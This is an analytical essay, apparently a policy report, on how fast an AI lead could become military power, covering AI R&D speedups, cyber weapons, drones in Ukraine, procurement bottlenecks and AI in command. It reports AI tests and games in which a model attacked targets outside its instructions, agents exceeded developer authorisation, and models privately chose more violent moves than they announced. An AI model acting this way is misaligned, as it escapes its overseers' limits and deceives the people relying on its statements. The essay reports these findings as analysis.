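Governments have built major weapons in far less than 12 years without AI. The Manhattan Project took about three years, cost about $2 billion and employed around 125,000 people at its peak. It tried several ways of producing bomb material at once because nobody knew which would work, and it started building factories before scientists had finished the research behind them.

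The laboratory at Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, received only about 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money. More than 80 per cent went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced uranium and plutonium, and the United States didn't have enough enriched uranium for a bomb until July 1945. An AI that did the work of Los Alamos ten times faster would therefore have brought the bomb forward very little, unless it also found a quicker way to make the material.

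Los Alamos also needed the material to find out whether its ideas were right. In 1944 it had to abandon its first plan for a plutonium bomb after measurements showed that plutonium from a reactor behaved differently from the tiny samples scientists had studied before. Some had suspected a problem, and an AI might have predicted it sooner, but nobody could be sure until a reactor had made enough plutonium to measure.

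The US Navy began developing Polaris, a nuclear missile that submarines could launch from underwater, at the end of 1956. The first submarine to carry it went on patrol in November 1960. The Navy saved time by adding a missile section to a submarine already under construction. It also accepted a first version with a shorter range than it wanted, and deployed better ones in 1962 and 1964. GAO now recommends much the same approach, in which a programme fields a useful first version early, called a minimum viable product, and then improves it.

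Polaris became famous for a computerised method of scheduling its thousands of tasks. Harvey Sapolsky (1972), in *The Polaris System Development*, concluded that the method did little to speed up the work and was mainly useful for impressing outsiders, who then left the programme alone. The case is a warning against crediting computers with what money, priority and freedom from interference achieved, though it does not show that better planning software never helps.

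People tend to remember the crash programmes that worked and forget failures such as the nuclear-powered aircraft, on which the United States spent about 15 years and $1 billion before President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. Crash programmes occupy the best engineers and the attention of senior officials, so a government can run only a few at once. AI might lift this limit by providing as many capable engineers and managers as the government has chips to run. The government could then start dozens of crash programmes together, though they would still have to share test ranges, skilled technicians and suppliers.

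### How far AI speeds up research now

The best measurements of how much AI speeds up research come from AI companies, which use AI to build their next models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most independent of these studies. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports its main result, that the scores of Anthropic's models on a version of Epoch's Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* puts AI's share at about 80 per cent.

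This estimate is new and uncertain. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, documents released with Anthropic's recent models first gave a speedup of at least 1.5 times, then one of about 1.7, which rose to 1.9 when unreleased models were included. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it might help competitors. A rival government would have the same difficulty judging how fast an American lead was growing.

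Anthropic's staff report much bigger gains than the doubling that METR measured. In informal polls, people using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what they had reported with an earlier model a few months before. People often overestimate how much AI helps them, but there is another reason for the difference. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says that the company's engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and that checking the code had become a new bottleneck. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports a later Anthropic study in which AI agents spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for people to respond. If programmers at a company that builds AI can't keep up, a military certification office probably couldn't either.

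People still direct most of the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much AI research the company's model Claude does. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work without people in any area that Anthropic measured.

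OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of their own. OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and only a tiny part of the agents' output was high-level planning.

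It is unclear how much of this would carry over to weapons. AI can improve software quickly partly because it can test software quickly. Anthropic asks each new model to make the same small AI training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The models rewrite the code, run it, time it and try again. Five test flights would be too few for a model to learn to build a hypersonic missile this way.

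Success on a small scale may not carry over to a large one. Anthropic also gave a group of AI agents an open problem about whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent in a week. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Engineers often see a part that worked in the laboratory fail in a complete aircraft.

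METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would stop AI from speeding up AI research further, but the slowest parts of a weapons programme are different from those of making better models. If AI doubled the speed of weapons design, which is roughly its effect on progress at Anthropic, the 12-year programme in the example would still take 9.6 years.

### Cyber weapons

Cyber weapons are the closest thing to a real test of how fast AI could produce a new weapon, because they don't need a factory. AI is already good at finding software flaws, the first step in making a cyber weapon. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos Preview had found more than ten thousand serious flaws within the first weeks of Project Glasswing, faster than defenders could patch them.

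The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has tested whether they can carry out whole simulated attacks as well as find flaws. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three out of ten attempts. The network had no human defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

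In September the institute published results for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested without OpenAI's cyber safeguards. The runs were all simulated, and in 29.2 per cent of them the model attacked targets outside its instructions through the targets' software suppliers. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent. A general would have as much reason to worry about such a high rate as to welcome it. The Stuxnet worm did little harm in the many countries besides Iran where it infected computers, but a weapon that chose extra targets itself could bring new enemies into a war.

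OpenAI assesses the dangers of its models under its Preparedness Framework. On 7 August, after finding preliminary evidence that its model Astra might have "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level, it moved work on the model into more secure research environments. On 1 September it confirmed the rating, which it had never given to a model before. "Critical" means roughly that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given a general goal. OpenAI was judging its own product, and a cautious company might give the rating before it was certain.

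In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other people to use. Current AI can therefore breach a real company's network. Unlike a nuclear command network, however, Hugging Face has to let millions of strangers connect to its computers.

Laboratory tests usually measure whether a model can break into a system within a few hours or days. A military cyberattack may depend on the lasting access that Winter-Levy described, on causing damage at a chosen minute, and on knowing that the attack worked before pilots fly into the enemy's air defences. The defender may also unknowingly remove an intruder's access by replacing a computer or installing an update the week before the war.

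So F is not zero even for software. Suppose a state is seven months ahead in AI, and its rival would need one more month after catching up to find and patch the same flaws. If the leader could attack at once, it would have a window of eight months. If its hackers first needed a year to get into the right networks, the rival would have closed the flaws four months before the hackers were ready.

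## What recent wars show about turning AI into fighting power

Even hackers, whose weapon is only software, face an integration bottleneck when they need a year to get into the right networks. Whole armies face many more such bottlenecks, and people who doubt that an AI lead would be decisive base much of their argument on them. In 2026 The Cipher Brief estimated that the best American models were three to seven months ahead of openly available Chinese ones. It called that lead "effectively meaningless" in military terms because armed forces take years to absorb AI.

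Slow adoption can more than cancel a lead in AI. If one state takes four years to put a new model to work in its army, and a rival gets an equally good model seven months later but needs only two years, the rival's army will be using its model 17 months before the leader's.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's distinction between a sprint to build advanced AI and a marathon to spread it and profit from it. Jackson, who works at RAND, adds that accidents reduce the gains. If one country gains 100 units a year from AI and loses 40 to accidents, while another starts a year later, gains the same and loses only 10, the late starter catches up at the end of the third year.

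### What an army needs besides a better model

A model that finds targets or plans supplies needs the military's own data, which are often scattered across systems that don't connect. In 2021 the US deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, had to order the Pentagon to make its data visible, understandable and linked, according to Hicks and Sherman's *Move Fast and Scale*. The data must also match battlefield conditions. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps recognised a tank correctly 84 per cent of the time, while Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, was right about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Computer vision has improved since, but a new decoy can cause similar errors.

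The largest models run in data centres, so soldiers can't use them without a connection. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon allows access to its models only through the cloud, according to The Cipher Brief, so the Army can't build them into weapons or sensors. In March 2026 the Army announced Project ARIA, partly to develop AI that works when an enemy has cut communications.

Tests at home can miss what an enemy will do. The American company Skydio sent small drones to Ukraine, where Russian jamming made many of them useless. Its chief executive told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that the drone model had not done very well at the front.

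Procurement is a large part of why major American weapons take 12 years on average. Hicks's staff found that new products got stuck at several points, which officials call "valleys of death", including between basic research and advanced development, between a prototype and a funded programme, and between a programme and mass production. When Congress fails to pass a budget on time, the Pentagon must largely keep spending the same amounts on the same things. According to Hicks and Sherman, it was in that position for nearly five years between 2011 and 2023.

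Doctrine and pride can be harder to change than budgets. Robert Gates, defence secretary from 2006 to 2011, struggled to persuade Air Force leaders that drones belonged in the service's future. The Navy spent over a decade on a drone that could scout and strike from aircraft carriers, then turned it into the MQ-25, a tanker that refuels piloted jets. Hicks and Sherman say this may have been wise, but report that many people believe the Navy resisted the original idea because it threatened the status quo.

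Soldiers must also learn when to trust a machine, because an army that trusts AI too little wastes it and one that trusts it too much may shoot at the wrong target. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system ran largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software. The chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo in 2026 caused the same kind of problem.

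Sometimes a developer won't let an army use the best model as it wishes. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks, and it had a $200 million Pentagon contract from July 2025. The Cipher Brief reports that talks with the Pentagon broke down when the company refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

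### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine is the best evidence that an army can change quickly when it has to. Ukrainian officials said the country made more than two million drones in 2024. In March 2025 the defence ministry said it planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones that year, mostly cheap aircraft that a pilot steers through a camera.

Drones account for about 70 per cent of Russian casualties, according to an unattributed estimate in The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). They carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the American research institute CSIS. It also reports that Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles at Ukrainian cities in October 2025. The two percentages measure different things, and neither is exact. Drones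 film their own hits, so they probably get credit more often than artillery or mines, which may have stopped a vehicle before the drone arrived.

Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported in February 2025 that between 60 and 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. If 70 per cent fail, an army must launch more than three, on average, for each one that reaches its target.

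Both sides adapt quickly. The American analyst Daniel Patt told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, hit its target about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, Russian jamming had cut this to 6 per cent. Drone makers responded to jamming first by changing radio frequencies, then by trailing a thin optical fibre behind the drone so that there was no radio link to jam. The fibre needs no AI and has competed with AI guidance as an answer to jamming.

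The time a rival needs to field a counter, C in the formula for the leader's window, was therefore about six weeks for one advanced weapon. With an AI lead of seven months and a six-week counter, the leader would have a window only if it could field its new force in less than eight and a half months.

AI guidance is spreading, but humans still control most drones. The Ukrainian defence ministry has counted more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems, but that figure doesn't measure how many drones carry them. CSIS describes the need for a continuous link to a human operator as the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems. Even with the most common kind of AI guidance, which takes over when the link fails, a pilot picks the target.

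Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the same institute, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drone attacks that succeed from 10 to 20 per cent to 70 or 80 per cent, which would cut the number of drones needed for each hit by roughly four fifths. But she found that Ukraine ordered only about 10,000 drones with AI guidance in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the drones it made. The army would surely have wanted far more if the guidance worked that well everywhere, so cost, supply or reliability probably limited orders.

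### AI and the choice of targets

Public evidence about AI and targeting in the wars of 2025 and 2026 is thinner, because armies keep their methods secret and their suppliers promote their products. According to The Cipher Brief, American intelligence agencies concluded in their annual threat assessment of March 2026 that AI had already influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent conflicts. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press in June 2025 that AI had helped sift large amounts of data as Israel chose people and sites to strike in Iran.

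The clearest gain from AI is in staff work. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, could do the targeting work that took about 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They did this largely in exercises, where no enemy was attacking their headquarters or feeding them false information.

When AI finds targets faster, the delay shifts to the people who check them. If an officer takes ten minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets a day requires about 21 officers working eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds per target, one officer could do it. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike in Gaza, and that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The Israeli military denied that it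 used AI to identify militants and said that analysts check each target independently.

It is also hard to tell how much AI contributed to victory. Israel killed many of Iran's senior commanders in the first hours of its June 2025 attack, but it had the help of years of espionage and control of the air. Israel and the United States were bombing Iran again within a year. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced a project to give AI agents a larger part in both. The announcement is evidence of the Pentagon's aims but not of how well the agents would perform in combat.

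### Replicator and the Autonomous Warfare Command

In August 2023 Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to give American forces "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025 to counter the size of China's armed forces. The Pentagon planned to spend $1 billion on it over two years. The exact number fielded is secret, but the Washington Times (2025) found that it seemed to be only hundreds by the deadline. T.S. Allen, who had directed the programme's first phase, also spoke of hundreds of drones and suggested that thousands more were on contract (DefenseScoop, 2025).

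Some people who worked on Replicator told The Washington Times that ordinary purchasing rules made the deadline almost impossible to meet. Others blamed the choice of new companies whose products were still prototypes, or a new administration that saw the programme as its predecessor's. The office in charge also depended on the armed services, some of which disliked it.

Hicks and Sherman argue that Replicator's purpose was to change how the Pentagon buys weapons, and that its approach and funding have survived. They ran the programme, so they have reason to defend it, but deliveries did increase. In 2026 the Pentagon sent Central Command, which covers the Middle East, more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, over 100 unmanned vessels and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026). In early 2026 the Army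 also began issuing "launched effects", small drones that vehicles and aircraft can release, and by late November it had delivered nearly 1,500 to 11 divisions, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

A bigger effort, the Drone Dominance programme, is meant to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. That is about $2,900 each. Ukraine's plan for 2025 involved about 26 times as many drones a year.

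Wartime pressure explains much of the difference. The United States itself moved quickly when roadside bombs were killing its soldiers in Iraq. Gates pushed through the purchase of tens of thousands of armoured vehicles called MRAPs, which cut casualties by about 75 per cent compared with Humvees. But unlike Replicator, the MRAP programme used proven technology and had an almost unlimited budget.

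On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, or AUTOWARCOM. It would be a combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from every service in one region or for one kind of task. The United States has 11 of these. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it would have some of the powers of a separate service, and that a team called Project Agincourt would spend the next year preparing it. The services are also creating new military occupations so that soldiers can make a career in autonomous warfare. Southern Command, which covers most of Latin America, set up its own, smaller Autonomous Warfare Command in April.

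The new command is due to open on 1 October 2027, but it needs legislation. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported that its start-up money depended on a budget bill that might not pass, and by late November the bill had reached a dead end. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes a 3 December memo that calls for choosing a nominee by early January to lead the command, but support in Congress looks weak. Even if everything goes to plan, the command will take a year to open, which is longer than the estimated American lead in AI. According to Inside Government Contracts, the Pentagon's 2027 budget request included about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over Replicator and had previously received about $226 million.

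### How long electricity took

Ding and Dafoe (2021) make the longest historical comparison in *Engines of Power*, a study of general-purpose technologies such as steam engines, electricity and computers. These technologies keep improving, have many uses and depend on other inventions to be fully useful. Ding and Dafoe argue that such technologies change armed forces through many small improvements and better factories, and that the largest effects take decades.

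The electrification of factories shows why. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved little by itself. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the machines. Industry had dynamos in the 1870s, but electricity didn't have its full effect on American manufacturing until the 1920s.

Armed forces were also slow to adopt new technology. The British navy introduced electric firing of guns in the early 1870s, but by 1914 only about half the ships in its battle fleet could aim and fire their guns together from one central point. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, but radar, which uses their reflections, became important only in the 1940s. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers thought it would let people on shore give them orders at sea. It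 took the First World War and action by Congress and the president to finish the change.

Electricity mattered far more for communications than for destruction, although many people had expected it to produce a war-winning weapon. In 1911 a magazine predicted that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores from a distance. Predictions about which weapons superintelligence will invent could be wrong in the same way.

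Ding and Dafoe compare electricity with submarines, which were a single kind of weapon. Modern submarines appeared around 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial fleets of them. Russia kept up reasonably well in submarines but fell behind in electrical communications because it had too few electrical firms and engineers. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, the Germans could listen to Russian marching orders and captured about 100,000 men. This suggests that a state with many competent AI engineers will gain the most from AI, even if another state has the best researchers.

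The comparison also helps explain why small drones have spread faster in Ukraine than AI guidance, automated supply and better planning. The drones spread in three years, much as submarines did, because they are one kind of weapon that soldiers can learn to use in weeks.

Ding and Dafoe calculate that if AI followed electricity's timetable, starting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its most important military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. They concede that newer technologies may be spreading faster and that one historical case is not conclusive. They also wrote before chatbots, when AI that could do an engineer's work was much further away.

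### Whether superhuman AI could do the integrating

When factories adopted electricity, people had to invent new layouts, train electricians and persuade owners. Superhuman AI might do much of the equivalent work for its own adoption. Aschenbrenner makes a version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*. He expects companies to find today's AI awkward to use because they must change their work to suit it, and to find it much easier to adopt an AI that could join like a new remote employee, read the old files and learn the job. He thinks such workers might arrive before firms have finished adopting the weaker systems.

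An army could then use AI to clear most of the paperwork from its own bottlenecks. Some delays would remain:

| Bottleneck | What superhuman AI could do | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Clean old records and connect databases | Collecting signals and images that nobody has recorded |
| Networks | Write the software and shrink models to fit on a drone | Making and installing chips, radios and satellites |
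| Testing | Run millions of simulated trials | Real trials, and learning how the enemy will respond |
| Procurement | Draft contracts, compare bids and manage suppliers | Votes on money, official decisions and factory building |
| Training | Tutor each soldier and copy skills between machines | Practice for the people who remain |
| Doctrine | Invent new tactics and try them in war games | Persuading commanders to give up power or favourite weapons |
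| Trust | Explain its advice and build up a record | Finding out whether its advice is reliable and honest |

People could choose to remove many of the delays that AI can't. A president could let an AI system award contracts tomorrow, and a frightened government might do so. That would be faster, but it would remove the checks that catch mistakes, theft and disobedience. Anthropic's AI agents already spend most of their session time waiting for people, and a general who wanted agents to work faster would have to let them make decisions without asking.

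A state could also build a new army beside its old one instead of converting it. A force of robots would not need recruits, new career paths or the approval of retired generals, and its doctrine could change with a software update. Ukraine created a separate branch for unmanned systems in 2024. But Replicator is discouraging, because its office still needed the existing services to pay for its drones and use them. Fearon's point that organisations make decisions through many people who disagree would still apply unless a government gave the new army its own money, factories and bases.

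It seems likely that superhuman AI would integrate itself much faster than electricity did, and that the 2050s are a poor guide to its timetable. But a few months looks too short for anything that has to be built and tried against an enemy. The Army took most of a year to get launched effects to 11 divisions, even though it had already developed them.

### What weaker AI can show about stronger AI

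The wars in Ukraine and the Middle East are good evidence about limits that don't depend on how capable the AI is. Radio links will still be vulnerable to jamming, and factories will still have to replace losses. The best evidence about the role of institutions is the contrast between Ukraine's millions of drones and the hundreds from the US Replicator program, although Replicator's drones were generally more complicated and expensive.

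These wars are weak evidence about the effects of a large AI lead. Russia and Ukraine had similar technology and copied each other within months, so neither stayed far ahead. The six weeks it took to defeat the Excalibur shell also reflect the speed of human work. Neither side had an AI that could examine a captured drone and send a tested countermeasure to every unit the same day.

If such an AI existed, faster integration would help the leader more than its rival, as long as the lead itself didn't shrink. For example, suppose the leader starts work on a new force that takes 12 months to field, and seven months later its rival starts on a counter that takes six weeks. The counter is ready three and a half months before the force. If AI makes both sides' work ten times faster but the lead is still seven months, the force takes about five weeks and the counter about four days, so the leader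 has the force for roughly six months before the rival can counter it. Slow adoption by the leader's military therefore protects a state that is behind in AI, and that state would lose this protection if the leader learned to adopt new weapons as quickly as it invented them.

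## Games and simulations of AI in command

An army whose AI systems didn't have to wait for people could adopt and fight with new weapons much faster than one whose systems did. Governments would therefore be tempted to let AI make decisions that officers and ministers make today. No state has let AI decide its strategy, so the evidence on what would happen if one did comes from games, trials, simulated crises and a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents went beyond what their developers had authorised.

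### Why a state might delegate

CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* reports that AI is cutting some military decisions from days to minutes. Headquarters now have far more to read, and Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025) describes how they have added staff to handle information from the air, space and computer networks, until the extra people mostly get in each other's way. Large staffs are also easy to find and kill. An American general called Ukraine "the graveyard of command posts", according to Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* (2024).

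How much a faster decision helps depends on how long everything else takes. If a staff plans for three hours and its tanks then need 20 hours to get into position, instant planning would shorten the operation by only 13 per cent. If a missile will arrive in five minutes and an officer needs two minutes to decide, removing the officer frees 40 per cent of the available time. This is why air and missile defences have had automatic modes for decades. Leaders usually have days or weeks to decide whether to start a war, so the pressure to delegate that decision is much weaker. A president warned of a nuclear attack, however, might have only minutes to respond. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

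A state that distrusts its own AI might still delegate command to it if it feared that a rival would do so first. It would struggle to tell whether the rival had done so, because the same software can advise a general one day and give the orders the next, and satellites could not detect the change. But the rival gains from going first only if its AI makes good decisions as well as fast ones.

### Why a human veto weakens

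An AI can advise a person who makes the decision, choose an action that a person can stop, or decide alone. In practice, the first two can come close to the third. For example, +972 Magazine reported that some Israeli officers approved targets after 20 seconds, which left them little time to reject the advice they were formally taking.

Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 strikes, of which 20 are mistakes. An officer who checks them stops half of the mistakes but also wrongly stops 5 per cent of the good strikes, which prevents 10 mistakes and blocks 49 good strikes. If a better AI makes only two mistakes in 1,000, the same officer prevents one and blocks about 50 good strikes. As the AI improves, the officer's veto looks more like an obstacle, and a commander under pressure will want to remove it. Yet the one mistake it prevents might be the worst of the war. In 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese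 embassy in Belgrade because planners had the wrong location for their target.

This officer can at least recognise some errors. If the AI is much better than people at planning, the officer may mistake its best ideas for errors and its worst for sensible ones, and so either reject good plans or approve everything. CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* notes that trust is essential to working with machines, but training would help the officer only if there were some way to tell which proposals were good.

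Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, call the usual promise of human approval for every lethal strike "as obvious as it is wrong". They think approval of a particular strike comes far too late, because the AI has by then chosen what to look for, which reports to rely on and which options to leave out. People would have more influence if they set limits beforehand, such as areas the AI may not attack, because they can judge a limit without understanding each plan.

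A good record could also justify trust, but only for decisions that an army makes often. Thousands of supply plans would soon show whether an AI was reliable at supply, but nobody could build a similar record for nuclear crises. The US Marine Corps defines command as the authority and responsibility to make decisions, rooted in judgment, according to the Mitchell Institute's *Distributed Judgment* (2026). A general who approved plans without being able to assess them would still be responsible for them but would no longer be using judgment.

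### Superhuman play in strategy games

AI has been better than people at some strategy games for almost 30 years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his generation, by four games to one. In the second game, AlphaGo made a move that commentators at first thought was a mistake. It had estimated that a human would play that move about one time in 10,000. A human supervisor with a veto might well have blocked the move.

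Researchers then moved on to games that have more in common with war. In StarCraft II, a computer game in which players build armies and can't see most of what the enemy is doing, DeepMind's AlphaStar placed above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players in 2019. Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War, depends on making and breaking alliances. In 2022, Meta's Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy online, negotiating by text message, and finished in the top tenth of participants who had played more than once. Cicero played at a human level, and AI had by then reached a superhuman level only in versions of the game without negotiation.

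Even superhuman programs can have weaknesses that a beginner would not. In 2022 researchers trained a program to look for flaws in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although it played too badly to beat human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, learned the attack and won 14 games out of 15. KataGo's developers trained it against the attack, but researchers then found new ones. An enemy would look for the same kind of flaw in an AI commander, which could still have one after a long run of victories.

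### Trials in the air and at headquarters

In August 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a contest between AI programs in simulated dogfights. The winner, made by a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five. But the simulator gave the program perfect information about where its opponent was, and the program relied on head-on gun attacks that the Air Force forbids in training because of the risk of collision.

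DARPA then put AI pilots into the X-62A, a modified F-16. The aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, while engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of its software. By the end it had fought practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, passing within about 600 metres of it. Safety pilots were on board but did not have to take over. DARPA never announced who won, so the flights show that AI can fly a fighter safely in close combat but not that it fights better than a person.

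The German company Helsing and the Swedish manufacturer Saab tested AI at longer range in 2025. Their system flew a Gripen fighter, manoeuvred it into position against a real opponent, chose the target and told the pilot when to fire. The pilot still decided whether to fire.

The US Air Force has tested AI on battle management, which means matching aircraft and weapons to targets as a fight develops. In September 2025 Major General Robert Claude said that in one experiment the AI took about eight seconds to produce ten plans, while a human team took about 16 minutes to produce three, though not all of the AI's plans would have worked. The Air Force later reported that in another experiment 97 per cent of the best AI tool's plans were workable, compared with 48 per cent of the human teams'. That comparison favours the AI because it is between the best of several tools and ordinary staffs,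 and the Air Force was judging a programme it wanted to continue. Still, the experiments are reasonable evidence that AI can already do a narrow planning job faster than officers and at least as well.

### What separates a game from war

A game program learns by playing an enormous number of games. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It could do so because Go has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and everyone agrees who has won. A general cannot fight the same war twice, and an enemy can use a weapon nobody anticipated.

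A simulator can replace some of this practice, but the AI then learns to win in the simulator, with all its errors. In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* (2020), Zhang, Xu and colleagues experimented with AI that plans air missions and found a trade-off between running simulations fast and making them accurate enough for the lessons to carry over to real aircraft. They also warned that changing the reward, the score the AI learns to maximise, can alter its behaviour drastically and unexpectedly. An AI commander rewarded for destroying tanks, for instance, might learn to prolong a war so it can destroy more.

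The objection is weaker for language models, which can draw on written history and don't need millions of practice wars. A superhuman language model might reason well about situations it had never seen. But it would still face the limits on prediction that Fearon describes, and its commander would have no score to check the model's judgment against.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in charge of nuclear-armed states. The models played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, against each other and against copies of themselves. One state had 1,944 warheads and better technology, and the other had 347 warheads and a larger army. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a dispute over resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival.

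On each turn, a model first assessed the crisis and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them only as descriptions, without numbers or a ranking. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, to represent an accident or a misunderstood order, and the opponent could not tell.

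At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened an all-out strike. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, from a minimal one to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The other side reduced its level of violence after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

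| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened an all-out strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% |

The wins do not include games in which a model played itself. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two GPT-5.2 made an extreme choice that a simulated accident escalated to all-out war.

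GPT-5.2's behaviour is the most relevant to delegating military decisions to AI. Without a deadline, it was so restrained that its opponents learned to ignore it, and it lost every game against another model. When the scenario set a final turn, it used nuclear weapons in every game. In one, it held back for 18 turns and then, on the last, ordered a large nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold. A defence ministry that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended exercises would have thought it cautious. Payne suspects that training had made it reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. He can't prove this from outside OpenAI, and he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of each scenario.

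Claude's low-level moves matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but 60 to 70 per cent of its more violent moves went further than it had announced. If two governments used such systems, each would have good reason to doubt the other's messages in the most dangerous part of a crisis.

The game's rules explain some of the violence. Territory went to whichever side escalated further, in proportion to the gap between their actions, so a state that made concessions would lose ground. The game ended once one side led by five points of territory, so a state that won with a nuclear strike never faced retaliation, and mutual destruction happened only if both sides chose all-out war at the same time. Payne's results are therefore poor evidence that an AI would start a nuclear war against a rival whose submarines at sea could strike back.

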